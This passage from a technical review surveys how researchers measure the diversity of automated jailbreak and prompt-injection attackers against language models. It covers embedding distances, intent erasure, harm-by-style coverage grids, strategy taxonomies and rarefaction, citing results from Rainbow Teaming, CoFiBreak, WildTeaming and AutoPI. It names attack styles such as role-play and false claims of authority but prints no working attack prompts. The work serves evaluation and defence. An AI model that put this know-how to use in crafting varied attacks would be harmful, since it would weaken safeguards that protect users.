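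That inference is weaker than it looks, because an attacker that repeats itself completely can still get a respectable Distance_Seed from the variety of its seeds. If an attacker makes the same change to every seed, the change vectors are identical and Distance_Seed is 0, as it should be. But if it ignores the seed and writes the same attack every time, each change vector is that attack minus a different seed. Subtracting one change vector from another cancels the attack and leaves the distance between the seeds. For unrelated seeds and vectors of length one, this is √2, or 1.41, which is not very far below the published scores. Neither paper shows any sign that this happened, but the score can't rule it out.

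### Removing the intent directions

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, took a different approach. They noticed that their attacker would pursue quite different goals with almost the same pattern of text, and they wanted a measure of what they call style or tactics. Their method has three steps:

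1. Embed the plain attack goals in a batch and find the set of directions that these vectors span.
2. Remove from each attack's vector the part that lies along those directions: style(e) = e − eP, where P is the matrix that projects a vector onto the goal directions.
3. Calculate cosine similarity on what is left.

If the only goal direction were (1, 0), removing it would turn an attack at (0.8, 0.6) into (0, 0.6). An attack at (0.99, 0.14) would become (0, 0.14) and count just as much, because cosine similarity ignores length, even though nearly all of its original vector was intent and the remainder may be mostly noise. Scores before and after removal are therefore not on the same scale. An untrained attacker in the paper had an overall diversity of 0.24 and a style diversity of 0.67.

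Beutel and colleagues trained one version of their attacker with a reward for overall diversity and another with a reward for style diversity, three times each. On jailbreaks, the first scored 0.15 overall and 0.38 on style, and the second scored 0.14 and 0.48, so each did better on the measure it was trained on. The researchers rightly regard this as evidence that the method works as intended. It also means that a high score on either measure is weak evidence of diversity in general when the attacker was trained on that measure.

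Song and colleagues remove the intent with a more general tool. *LEACE* (2023) is a method for erasing a labelled concept from vectors while changing them as little as possible. It rests on a neat equivalence: no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess at predicting the label exactly when the vectors of every class have the same average. With intents as the labels, the method shifts the vectors until the average attack on intent A coincides with the average attack on intent B, and so on for all of them. The formula is

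r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the average vector and W rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions. P then picks out the directions in which intents differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Unlike Beutel and colleagues' projection, this works from the attacks themselves and their labels, not from the wording of the goals.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, so a more flexible one might still recover the intent, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. It also holds for the data as a whole, not within each subgroup. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes this point about such methods in general. For example, the intent could still be plainly readable within the role-play attacks alone.

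A more basic difficulty arises if intent and strategy are correlated. For example, an attacker might use role-play for every attack on intent A and stepwise requests for every attack on intent B. Equalising the two averages then removes the difference in strategy as well as the difference in topic, because nothing in the data distinguishes them. An attacker that chose a suitable strategy for each intent could therefore lose credit for its variety. For their evaluation, Song and colleagues fitted a single eraser on the attacks of many attackers, which should reduce this problem, since different attackers presumably pair intents and strategies differently.

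### How removal changes the rankings

*CoFiBreak* reports the within and across scores for ten attackers, each with and without erasure. These are the AdvBench results for six of them, on the halved scale:

| Attacker | Within | Across | Within, intent erased | Across, intent erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 0.221 | 0.408 | 0.236 | 0.259 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 0.254 | 0.406 | 0.171 | 0.193 |
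| TROJail | 0.243 | 0.393 | 0.350 | 0.340 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.269 | 0.372 | 0.212 | 0.243 |
| CoFiBreak | 0.274 | 0.372 | 0.344 | 0.363 |
| SEMA | 0.103 | 0.338 | 0.143 | 0.174 |

On the plain across score, Jailbreak-R1 ranks second of the ten attackers, just above TROJail. After erasure it drops to eighth, scoring 0.193 to TROJail's 0.340. CoFiBreak, the researchers' own attacker, rises from a tie for fifth to first. A reader could therefore form quite different ideas of which attackers repeat themselves, depending on which score they saw.

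Song and colleagues recommend the erased columns and use the last one for their main results. Their own attacker, CoFiBreak, leads that column on AdvBench, but they trained it with a reward for distance after the removal of intent. Like Beutel and colleagues' attackers, it therefore does well on a measure similar to its own training objective. TROJail leads in the other erased column for AdvBench and in both erased columns for HarmBench, a second list of requests, although the across scores for HarmBench are almost equal (0.366 against 0.363).

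A small test on 30 intents suggests that the erased distance isn't simply a measure that favors CoFiBreak. The researchers trained a version without erasure in the reward and compared both versions on the plain within-intent score, which involves no erasure. The version trained with erasure was still more diverse, scoring 0.259 against 0.220.

The AdvBench scores are also hard to explain. Song and colleagues calculated them with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which has 384 dimensions, while AdvBench has 520 intents. The averages of 520 groups will generally differ in all 384 directions, and removing all of those directions would put every attack at the same point and make every score zero. The published scores aren't zero, so something must have limited the removal. Perhaps the software ignored directions in which the intents differed only slightly, but the paper doesn't say. HarmBench has only 159 intents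 in this test, so many directions remain after the removal. There too, Jailbreak-R1 is ahead of TROJail before erasure (0.442 against 0.425) and behind it afterwards (0.320 against 0.366). The reversal therefore doesn't depend on the AdvBench scores, though its size on AdvBench might depend on whatever limited the removal.

### Encoders, long attacks and nonsense

All of these scores depend on the encoder. When Su and colleagues switched encoders, mean pairwise distance went from weak to reasonable at detecting both the number of topics and how evenly they were represented. With a third encoder, it was strong on evenness but still weak on number. With an encoder trained to represent writing style, it did not detect topics at all, as expected. This last result is somewhat encouraging for measuring attack strategy, which might need an encoder that ignores topic. But writing style isn't strategy,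 and Su and colleagues tested only whether the encoder could detect topics.

*CoFiBreak* used two large encoders to show that intent dominates similarity, but scored the attackers with a third, smaller one. Intent probably dominates there as well, but the published results don't show by how much. Repeating the similarity test with the scoring encoder would take little effort and would show how much a change in strategy can be expected to change the distance.

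Embedding distance may also depend on wording more than people usually assume. Song and colleagues replaced the embedding part of their training reward with self-BLEU or with n-gram overlap. The resulting attackers had within-intent embedding distances of 0.253 and 0.260, against 0.259 for the original. Training an attacker to avoid repeating words therefore produced about as much embedding distance as training it on embeddings. This could mean that avoiding shared words leads to really different attacks, or that rewording alone can increase the distance.

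Longer attacks are harder to measure. Su and colleagues tested single sentences and left paragraphs and documents as an open question. Encoders accept a limited amount of text, and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 by default drops everything after 256 tokens (word pieces), or roughly 200 English words. Two attacks that begin with the same long role-play and differ only after the cutoff could therefore have a distance of 0.

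For attacks that span several messages, Song and colleagues compare first messages with first messages, second with second, and so on, then average the results. This keeps each text short, but if the same moves appear one message later in one conversation than in another, the method compares different moves at each step and finds a large distance. The same table also compares attackers that write a single long prompt with attackers that write five short messages, so some of the difference between them may be due to the format. Distance also doesn't identify the strategies behind it, so Song and colleagues count named strategies separately.

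Any score that rewards dissimilarity can also reward nonsense. Beutel and colleagues found that their attacker could easily raise its diversity by adding arbitrary text, so they introduced a length penalty. They also report that one baseline's attacks seemed highly diverse by their measures but looked fairly uniform to a human reader. In *CoFiBreak*, an attacker that received diversity rewards even for ineffective attacks reached the highest within-intent distance in the main comparisons, 0.321, but its ASR@1 fell from 67% to 41%.

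None of these papers tested pure gibberish, and its effect is hard to predict, because an encoder might scatter meaningless strings or put them all in one region. If it scattered them, a few could greatly increase measured diversity. For example, replacing ten of 100 identical attacks with strings unrelated to the other attacks and to each other would raise the mean pairwise distance from 0 to 0.19 and the Vendi score from 1 to about 1.7. Measuring only successful attacks, as Hong and colleagues do, would remove the strings that fail, but not meaningless padding around an attack that works.

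## Coverage of harm categories and attack styles

Embedding distance can show that two attacks differ, but it doesn't identify the harm or the technique. A grid identifies both, with harm categories such as violent crime, privacy or self-harm as rows and attack styles such as role-play, slang or false claims of authority as columns. Each cell combines one harm category with one attack style.

Cell coverage = cells with at least one successful attack / all cells in the grid

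Researchers often take the harm categories, which form the rows, from the list of hazards that a safety classifier recognises. The attack styles, which form the columns, are less standard because no specialised classifier for them exists. To place an attack in a cell, researchers need a label for each axis. A model can label the harm category from the target's answer and the style from the attack. Researchers can instead use the category and style they told the attacker to aim for, and assume the attack matches them.

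### Equal success, unequal coverage

In a hypothetical grid of ten harm categories and ten attack styles, two methods each make ten attempts per cell, or 1,000 attempts per method, and each succeeds 300 times. Method A succeeds three times in every cell, while Method B always succeeds with three of the styles and never with the other seven.

| Method | ASR per attempt | Categories with a success | Styles with a success | Cell coverage |
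|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| B | 30% | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 30% |

Making the target resistant to B's three styles would block all of B's successful attacks but only 30% of A's. Neither the ASR nor a list of harm categories would show this difference.

*AutoPI* controls for sample size, which can have a large effect on coverage. If successes landed at random on the 100 cells, 100 successes would fill about 63 cells and 300 would fill about 95.

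### Rainbow Teaming's archive

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, built the grid into the search for attacks. Their method is a form of quality-diversity search, which looks for many good solutions of different kinds instead of a single best one. It keeps an archive with one place for each of 100 combinations of risk category and attack style, and repeats three steps:

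1. The software picks an attack from the archive and a different cell for the new attack, favouring cells whose current attack is weak.
2. The attacker rewrites the old attack to suit the new cell's category and style.
3. The target answers, and a judge compares this answer with the answer to the cell's current attack. Whichever attack drew the more unsafe answer keeps the place.

Rainbow Teaming builds on MAP-Elites, an algorithm that measures the features of each new solution and then files it in the matching cell. Samvelyan and colleagues instead choose the cell before generating the attack. They give three reasons: a classifier might misfile attacks, an attacker without assigned cells might neglect whole categories, and the search can avoid wasting effort on cells that already hold effective attacks. As a result, however, an attack can be filed under role-play without using role-play.

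The final archive holds 100 attacks, one per cell. The paper's attack success rate (ASR) is the share of those attacks that draw an unsafe answer, so it measures cell coverage. An ASR of 92% against Llama 2-chat 7B means that about 92 cells hold a working attack, not that 92% of the attempts over 2,000 iterations worked.

GPT-4 judged whether an answer was unsafe in any way, while Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, counted an attack as successful only if the answer violated the cell's own risk category. The success rate with Llama Guard was 95%, no lower than with GPT-4 despite the stricter criterion. Neither classifier checked the attack style.

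A nearly full grid can still contain many near-copies of the same attack. Rainbow Teaming normally discards a new attack if its wording is too close to that of the attack it came from. When Samvelyan and colleagues turned this filter off, the archive's ASR rose from 92% to 99%, but its self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79 and its compression ratio from 3.1 to 6.4. Judged by coverage alone, this more repetitive archive is better. The categories overlap, so one effective prompt can fill several cells with small changes.

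### The quality-diversity score

Coverage gives a weak attack the same credit as a strong one. The quality-diversity score, or QD-Score, adds up the quality of the best attack in each filled cell:

QD-Score = Σ quality of the cell's best attack, summed over all filled cells

If quality runs from 0 to 1, a grid of 100 cells has a maximum score of 100. The score is hard to interpret without also knowing the coverage, because 50 cells with perfect attacks and 100 cells with attacks of quality 0.5 both score 50.

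*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports coverage of both harm categories and attack styles for its method, QDRT, which trains several attackers to specialise in different styles. Its grid has 154 cells, formed from 14 risk categories and 11 styles. Ten of the styles come from Rainbow Teaming, and the eleventh, "straightforward request", is for attacks that use no technique.

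QDRT uses models to assign each attack to a cell. Llama Guard 3 classifies the harm category from the target's answer, and GPT-4.1 labels the attack style in the main comparisons. An attack's quality is the probability that Llama Guard 3 assigns to "unsafe". Wang and colleagues count a cell as covered if it contains any attack, regardless of quality, so their coverage can be higher than the share of cells with a successful attack.

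These are some of their results against Llama-3.1-8B. REINFORCE is ordinary reinforcement learning that rewards successful attacks, and GFlowNets is a training method that samples attacks in proportion to their reward. The last column is the QD-Score divided by the number of filled cells.

| Attack set | Coverage | QD-Score | Average quality per filled cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public harmful requests, unmodified | 11% | 6.6 | 0.39 |
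| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 32.1 | 0.52 |
| REINFORCE | 58% | 64.2 | 0.72 |
| GFlowNets | 74% | 80.2 | 0.70 |
| QDRT | 96% | 102.2 | 0.69 |

QDRT's lead over the other two trained attackers comes mainly from filling more cells, since its average attack is not consistently stronger than theirs. On Gemma-2-9B its average is lower than both (0.62, against 0.67 for GFlowNets and 0.72 for REINFORCE), and on Qwen2.5-7B it is higher (0.86, against 0.82 and 0.78). The extra cells may be harder, which would lower QDRT's average.

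Coverage stops being informative once it is close to 100%. When Wang and colleagues varied QDRT's settings on Gemma-2-9B, coverage stayed between 96% and 99% while the QD-Score ranged from 87 to 100. They also plot an archive profile, the share of attacks in the archive whose quality exceeds each threshold, so that readers can choose their own definition of success.

### Filled cells without successes

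*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) used a grid of six strategies, six encodings (ways of disguising the text) and six ranges of prompt length. The grid has no harm categories because every attack uses the same placeholder request. Across four targets, the search filled 36 of the 216 cells, or 16.7%.

An attack fills an empty cell even if the target refuses it. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no attack scored above 0.4, the score for an ambiguous answer, so coverage would be zero if only successful attacks counted. The judge only checks for refusal phrases, and Mitra estimates from 50 responses that the judge is wrong about 12% of the time.

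The denominator of 216 is also questionable because some cells may be impossible to fill. One of the six strategies is called "encoding", and it is unclear what that means when the encoding is "none". Templates built around one fixed request probably can't produce every length. Mitra doesn't say how many cells an attack could fill, so 16.7% might be a poor result or close to the maximum. The fill rate levelled off after about 20 generations, which is consistent with both.

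### Setting the scope before or after the search

*Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) generates test questions top-down from a taxonomy to cover a broad range of user intentions. An attacker then continues each conversation and adapts to the target's answers. Every target gets the same opening questions, so a difference in coverage between two targets can't come from a difference in topics. But the questions span the taxonomy before any target has answered, so their breadth is informative about a target only after the successful attacks are counted.

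Other methods don't specify harm categories in advance. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) groups automated methods by whether their guidance about harm is explicit, implicit or both, and lists the work of Perez and colleagues as implicit. When the guidance is only implicit, someone has to define the categories afterwards to calculate coverage.

A third option is to let groups form by similarity during the search. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, call these groups species. They compared two measures of similarity and two rules for forming groups on the same 3,139 prompts. The four combinations produced 10, 167, 356 and 463 species, so the number of groups depends as much on the grouping method as on the attacks.

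The combination that produced ten species put 96% of the grouped prompts into one of them. Its rule links prompts in chains, so if A is similar to B and B is similar to C, all three can join the same species even if A and C have little in common. The combination that produced 167 species used the same rule, so the difference came from the measure of similarity. The 167-species combination used embedding distance, and 2% of its grouped prompts were off-topic for their species. The ten-species combination used a model's estimate of whether two prompts imply each other, which could count prompts on different topics as similar. The chains then joined those prompts, and 81% were off-topic.

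Shelar and Desell then ran each combination ten times with 2,000 evaluations per run. With the chain rule, the searches ended with a median of 55 species under embedding distance and two under the implication measure. Searches with either measure reached a median score of 0.80 for their 50 best prompts. Among prompts that scored above 0.9, however, the searches with the implication measure had 70 ungrouped prompts on only seven topics, and 34 of those prompts came from a single starting prompt. The searches with embedding distance had 21 species, whose best members covered 20 topics.

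Without topic labels, 70 would look better than 21. Shelar and Desell took the labels from the prompts that started every run, so even a search without a grid needed a list of topics to reveal the repetition. They recommend reporting success scores, group structure, semantic diversity and topic coverage together.

### Evenness and depth

A filled cell may contain one success or hundreds. Suppose method C also has 300 successes on the 10 by 10 grid, but 201 are in one cell and the other 99 cells have one each. Its coverage is 100%, the same as method A's.

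| Method | Cell coverage | Gini–Simpson index | Normalised entropy | Effective number of cells (squared form) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100 |
| B | 30% | 0.97 | 0.74 | 30 |
| C | 100% | 0.55 | 0.47 | 2.2 |

C is much less varied than B by the effective number, although it covers more than three times as many cells. Both facts matter to a developer because C has found a weakness in every cell, but 99 of those findings each rest on a single success, which could be luck or a judge's error.

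*ASPIRE* adds evenness indices of this kind to its count of distinct vulnerabilities. It tests prompt injection on agents, in which attacks are hidden in material the agent reads, such as emails. Each cell combines a harmful consequence, an injection method and an environment. The paper reports the number of combinations with at least one success, without dividing it by a total.

In one experiment, ASR was a poor measure of breadth. A version of the attacker that only followed up leads from its initial analysis had an ASR of 45.5% per test and found 24 combinations. A version that only explored had a lower ASR of 40.0% but found 81 combinations. The full system had an ASR of 52.4% and found 96.

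Separate indices for methods and consequences show where an attacker lacks variety. With Gemini-3.7-Flash as the attacker, the Gini–Simpson index was 0.674 for methods and 0.736 for consequences. With the smaller Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, it was 0.663 and 0.475. Both attackers therefore had an effective number of about three methods, but the effective number of consequences was 1.9 for the smaller model and 3.8 for the other. Normalised entropy for consequences was also lower for the smaller model, at 0.593 compared with 0.903.

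Normalised entropy depends on which categories the maximum includes. If an attacker's successes are split evenly between two of ten categories, the value is 0.30 when the maximum covers all ten categories and 1.00 when it covers only the two that occurred. *ASPIRE* refers to "valid categories", which suggests the first version but doesn't confirm it.

The paper also defines its indices over unique vulnerabilities, so repeated successes with the same combination appear not to count. If so, the indices measure how evenly the distinct combinations are spread over methods or consequences, but not how many successes support each one. The median number of successes per filled cell would be a simple supplement.

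### Wrong labels and intended cells

One attack is enough to fill a cell, so a few labelling errors can raise coverage a lot. Suppose a model labels the styles of method B's 300 successes and mislabels one in ten, with the errors spread evenly over the other nine styles. About 20 empty cells would then appear to contain a success, and coverage would rise from 30% to about 50%. Requiring at least two successes per cell would reduce the number of falsely filled cells to about three. This check isn't possible with an archive that keeps only the best attack in each cell, because the archive doesn't record how many successes each cell had.

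Wang and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the model that labelled the styles. They relabelled the attacks with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which they had not used in training or in the main evaluation. QDRT's QD-Scores fell by 2% to 10%, and it remained ahead of REINFORCE and GFlowNets on all three targets. This supports the ranking, but it doesn't show how often the two models agreed on an attack's label, because attacks can move between cells without changing the total. The test also kept the original toxicity scores from Llama Guard 3, which QDRT had trained on.

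Counting each attack in its intended cell avoids classifier errors, but it also counts attacks that missed that cell. Rainbow Teaming fills all 100 cells of its own grid when counted this way. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, where models assigned the cells, it covered only 40% to 66% of the grid, depending on the target. Some of the gap may come from attacks that missed their intended cells, but the grids, targets and starting prompts also differed, so the gap doesn't measure how often attacks missed.

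*X-AgentRed* (2026), which tests agents that work across several services, uses target harms to balance the sampling of scenarios but labels each harm from the observed actions and outcomes. If an attack targets one harm but causes another, it can therefore count toward the harm it caused.

The choice of judge can matter even more than the labels. Samvelyan and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for 100 harmful behaviours from the benchmark JailbreakBench. The prompts succeeded on 41 behaviours when Llama Guard was the judge, but on only seven when JailbreakBench's own classifier was used. On a separate grid of cyberattack tactics and prompt lengths, an automated judge counted every cell as a success for all four targets, but human experts accepted only 80% to 94%.

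### What the grid leaves out

The choice of grid can change a method's coverage even when its attacks stay the same. Suppose role-play is one of the three styles, out of ten, that work for method B, and the grid's designer splits it into five kinds. If B's successes include all five in every category, B now covers seven of 14 styles, and its coverage rises from 30% to 50%. If the designer instead splits a style that never works for B into five, B's coverage falls to 21%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a different list of styles could change their scores, and leave a systematic test to future work.

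A grid of harm categories and attack styles obscures differences between attacks when its cells are broad. For example, role-play as a doctor and role-play as a fictional villain fall in the same column unless the grid uses finer strategy labels.

Coverage measurements may miss new kinds of attack. QDRT's style judge must answer with one of eleven numbers, none of which means "other", so an attack that used an unknown technique would be counted under a known one. Adding an "other" option and reporting its share of the attacks would at least show that the list was incomplete. Harms outside the taxonomy are harder to detect, because a safety classifier may not flag the answer as unsafe.

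Even within the grid, high coverage doesn't limit how bad the remaining weaknesses are. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, prove this for archives in general, although their experiments concern models that score the steps of a mathematical argument, not jailbreaks. They distinguish three kinds of coverage:

- Visitation coverage is the share of cells in which the search tried at least one valid attack.
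- Exploit coverage is the share in which it found a working attack.
- Robustness coverage is the share for which, after repairs, there is a proven upper limit on how severe any attack can be.

Suppose a developer repairs a share ρ of the cells so that no attack in them has a severity above ε. At most 1 − ρ of the cells can then exceed ε. If U is the worst severity in the unrepaired cells, the average over cells is at most ρε + (1 − ρ)U. But the worst case can still be U, however large ρ is, because the worst cell may be among those the developer didn't repair.

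Shihab and Afrin illustrate this with a simulated grid of 576 cells, in which the worst severity starts at 1. Raising coverage from 55% to 82% left the worst remaining severity unchanged at 0.95. It was still 0.62 at 96% coverage, and 0.15 with only one cell left.

A model may also remain vulnerable to attacks in a filled cell after a repair. The archive contains only the worst attack that the search found there. Worse ones may exist, and training the model on that one example may not stop the others.

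Shihab and Afrin need a measure of distance between attacks to limit how severe the worst attack can be. If every possible attack lies within distance r of one that the developer has checked, and severity changes by at most L per unit of distance, then no attack can have a severity above ε + L × r. Both r and L would be very hard to establish for jailbreaks. Nobody can list all possible attacks to find r, and L may be large if changing a few words can turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

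## Counting distinct attack strategies

The grids in the previous section have ten or eleven attack styles, so no attacker can score higher than that. Counting strategies in more detail requires a rule for when two attacks are distinct. Researchers either compare the attacks with each other and set a limit on how similar two attacks can be and still count as distinct, or they compare each attack with a list of strategies and count how many of the listed strategies appear.

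Comparing attack texts with each other can give a very different count from comparing them with a list of strategies. If an attacker sends the same role-play prompt a hundred times, and that prompt also claims authority and asks for numbered steps, the first method finds one attack and the second finds three strategies.

### Similarity thresholds

In *JPRO*, Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2025) attacked models that read both images and text. They embedded each attack with CLIP, which encodes both, and counted attacks as unique if their similarity was below 0.6. Against GPT-4o, their attacker needed an average of 11.73 attempts to find five unique attacks on a HarmBench intent. Its first five successful attacks had an average distance of 0.76, or an average similarity of 0.24. This is far below the threshold, so the rule probably excluded few attacks, and the 11.73 attempts may mostly reflect how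 often the attacker succeeded.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) counts two attacks as distinct if their sentence embeddings have a similarity below 0.75. The choice of threshold affects the count more when typical similarities are close to it. For each number from one to five, the paper calculates the share of intents for which an attacker finds at least that many distinct successful attacks in 30 attempts, then averages the five shares. An attacker that always finds one successful attack but never a second distinct one would score 20%.

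These are its results against Vicuna-7B, an open model. PAIR uses a language model to propose and edit attacks, and AutoDAN, which predates AutoDAN-Turbo, evolves human-written jailbreaks.

| Attacker | ASR per intent | Average share with one to five distinct successes | Average similarity of first five successes | Strategy clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildTeaming | 93.1% | 88.1% | 0.722 | 55 |
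| PAIR | 94.3% | 59.5% | 0.790 | 27 |
| AutoDAN | 89.3% | 19.4% | 0.972 | 36 |

The three attackers have similar success rates, but AutoDAN almost never finds a second distinct attack. Its attacks are nearly identical, so this result would hold at any reasonable threshold. The gap between WildTeaming and PAIR depends more on the threshold. The threshold of 0.75 lies between their average similarities, so a typical pair of WildTeaming's attacks counts as distinct and a typical pair of PAIR's does not. At 0.85, many more of PAIR's attacks would probably count as distinct.

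AutoDAN also has more strategy clusters than PAIR, although its texts hardly vary. One likely reason is that a jailbreak written by a person can combine many techniques, and each one counts even if the attacker only sends versions of that jailbreak.

The number of attempts needed to find distinct attacks can be misleading when an attacker rarely finds them. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports that AutoDAN needs 1.41 attempts on one target and 1.53 on another, averaged over finding one to five distinct attacks. But finding *n* distinct attacks takes at least *n* attempts, so this average can't be below 3. The reported figures probably cover only the first attack.

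### Why no threshold fits every case

The similarities that Song and colleagues measured, described in the section on embeddings, show how hard it is to choose a threshold. With their Qwen encoder, attacks that shared both intent and strategy had an average similarity of about 0.71, so a threshold of 0.75 would count a typical pair as two distinct attacks. Attacks with the same intent but different strategies averaged 0.61 to 0.65, so a threshold of 0.6 would count a typical pair as the same attack. With OpenAI's encoder, 0.6 would separate the two averages. A threshold is only meaningful for the encoder and kind of attack it was checked on.

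The count also depends on how the software applies the threshold. Suppose attack B has a similarity of 0.82 to both A and C, while A and C have a similarity of 0.34 to each other. If the software keeps each attack that is sufficiently different from all those already kept, the count depends on the order. It is two if the software starts with A, because it discards B and keeps C, but one if it starts with B, because it discards both others. Clustering by chains of similar pairs, which produced one giant species for Shelar and Desell, also gives one. Reporting only the threshold therefore does not fully define the count.

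### Where strategy lists come from

Researchers can build a list of attack strategies from the jailbreaks people try. *WildTeaming at Scale* started with user-chatbot conversations from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Filters for harmful content left 16,854 prompts. The researchers read about 200 prompts by hand and found 35 strategies, then used GPT-4 to search every prompt for these and new ones. The output listed 105,438 strategies, counting repeats, each with a definition and a supporting excerpt.

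The researchers then clustered the definitions with a similarity threshold of 0.75, which left 5,688 clusters. They compared definitions rather than names because GPT-4 often gave the same technique very different names. The resulting list still depends on a threshold, but the threshold applies to descriptions of strategies instead of whole attacks, so the intent of each attack should affect the clustering less.

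The number 5,688 probably overstates how many different techniques users have. LMSYS-Chat-1M alone gave 2,526 clusters and WildChat gave 3,903. Pooling them removed only 741 of the 6,429 clusters, which would mean that most of the techniques in each collection were absent from the other. The two groups of users may differ that much, but many clusters may instead be slightly different descriptions of the same techniques.

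Other lists come from earlier attacks. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas and colleagues (2026) distilled jailbreaks into a dictionary of "skills", and Song and colleagues used 397 of its entries to count strategies. Some entries describe the request as much as the technique. For example, one covers requests for suppliers of illicit goods, which an attacker is likely to make if the intent is to obtain something but unlikely to make if it is to write a false news story. The count can therefore rise with the variety of intents even if the attacker approaches them all the same way.

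A list of strategies can also start from a theory. *AutoPI* uses PIAtlas, a taxonomy of prompt injections based on a simplified account of how a language model decides whether to follow a piece of text. For instance, the model must read the text, attribute it to a source and weigh reasons to comply. Each class of technique interferes with one such step. Obfuscation interferes with reading, and social engineering interferes with weighing reasons. The version in *AutoPI* has six classes, divided into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques, which are meant not to overlap. The entries describe how the attacker constructs the text rather than what the attacker wants, which should prevent confusion between technique and intent.

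### How finely the list is divided

PIAtlas can count at most 6, 34 or 132 kinds of attack for each attacker, depending on the level. *AutoPI* reports results at all three levels for successful injections against Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that use tools. It compares two versions of its own attacker with three others: PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies; Climbing the Hill, which uses reinforcement learning; and AutoDojo, which repeatedly rewrites its injections.

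| Attacker | Classes (of 6) | Techniques (of 34) | Sub-techniques (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, trying every sub-technique | 6 | 31 | 78 |
| AutoPI, refining one fixed injection | 5 | 20 | 35 |
| PIMiner | 6 | 22 | 48 |
| Climbing the Hill | 6 | 21 | 38 |
| AutoDojo | 5 | 21 | 38 |

Three of the attackers are tied on classes. The first version of AutoPI leads PIMiner by 41% on techniques and by 63% on sub-techniques. All three comparisons use the same injections, so a researcher who chose the level after seeing the results could report either a tie or a large lead.

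Song and colleagues tested the effect of granularity by clustering their 397 entries into shorter lists. They counted how many different strategies an average conversation contained:

| Attacker | 397 entries | 120 | 60 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoFiBreak | 3.07 | 2.51 | 2.37 | 2.07 | 2.25 | 1.85 | 1.87 |
| TROJail | 2.91 | 2.50 | 2.39 | 2.21 | 2.10 | 1.73 | 1.90 |
| SEMA | 2.67 | 2.25 | 2.16 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 1.78 | 1.77 |
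| AutoDAN-Turbo | 1.41 | 1.21 | 1.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.03 | 1.00 |

CoFiBreak leads on some lists and TROJail leads on others, so the table doesn't support ranking one above the other. Both are well above AutoDAN-Turbo on every list.

CoFiBreak's count rises from 2.07 with 30 entries to 2.25 with 20. Merging entries can't raise a count, so the shorter lists can't all be mergers of the longer ones. Song and colleagues probably clustered the original entries separately for each size, so some differences between columns come from how the entries were grouped as well as from the number of entries.

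### Rarefaction

More successes give an attacker more chances to show a rare strategy. *WildTeaming at Scale* concludes that users' prompts contain more distinct strategies than automated attacks do, with 5,688 clusters against 162 for PAIR. But the 5,688 clusters come from 105,438 reported strategies, and the 162 come from only 1,854. Dividing clusters by reported strategies reverses the ranking, with 5% for users and 9% for PAIR, but it doesn't correct for sample size, because the ratio tends to fall as the sample grows.

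Rarefaction, a method from ecology, reduces every attack set to the same number of successes before counting. Suppose one method has ten successes, split 7, 2 and 1 over three strategies, and another has three successes that all use different strategies. Both have found three strategies. To compare them fairly, take three successes at random from the first method and calculate how many strategies they would contain on average:

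E(n) = Σ [1 − C(N − Nᵢ, n) / C(N, n)], summed over all strategies i

Here N is the number of successes, Nᵢ is the number that use strategy i, n is the size of the draw, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that the draw misses strategy i, so one minus the fraction is the chance that the strategy appears.

There are C(10, 3) = 120 possible draws of three:

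| Strategy | Successes | Draws that miss it | Chance that it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 7 | C(3, 3) = 1 | 0.992 |
| Stepwise requests | 2 | C(8, 3) = 56 | 0.533 |
| Translation | 1 | C(9, 3) = 84 | 0.300 |

The chances add up to 1.825, so three successes from the first method include an average of 1.825 distinct strategies, compared with 3 for the second method.

The second method's variety might be due to luck. Of the 120 possible sets of three successes from the first method, 7 × 2 × 1 = 14 contain all three strategies, so an attacker as repetitive as the first method would look as varied as the second about 12% of the time. Rarefaction removes the advantage of a larger sample, but three successes are still too few to be strong evidence.

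Repeating the calculation for every n gives a curve. The first method's curve rises from 1 strategy at n = 1 to 1.51 at n = 2, 2.28 at n = 5 and 3 at n = 10. A curve that is still rising steeply at its end suggests that more successes would have revealed more strategies.

The formula also works when one attack uses several strategies, if Nᵢ is the number of attacks that use strategy i. These counts can then add up to more than N, but the formula still gives the correct chance of each strategy appearing.

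### CoFiBreak against SEMA

Song and colleagues used rarefaction to compare CoFiBreak with other attackers on HarmBench. They trained CoFiBreak with rewards for both success and diversity, while SEMA, an otherwise similar attacker, received rewards only for success. Both attackers wrote multi-message conversations and had ten attempts per intent. The researchers replayed the attacks on three targets that neither attacker had trained against.

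They put each attacker's successful attacks in random order, counted the different strategies seen after each attack, and averaged the counts over 80 random orderings. The result approximates the curve that the formula gives exactly. At equal numbers of successes, CoFiBreak had found this many times as many strategies as SEMA:

| Target | Strategies found, relative to SEMA | SEMA's ASR@10 | CoFiBreak's ASR@10 |
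|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 1.9 | 23.3% | 35.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 | 24.5% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.0 | 87.4% | 89.9% |

CoFiBreak was also ahead of the other attackers in the comparison at every number of successes that they shared.

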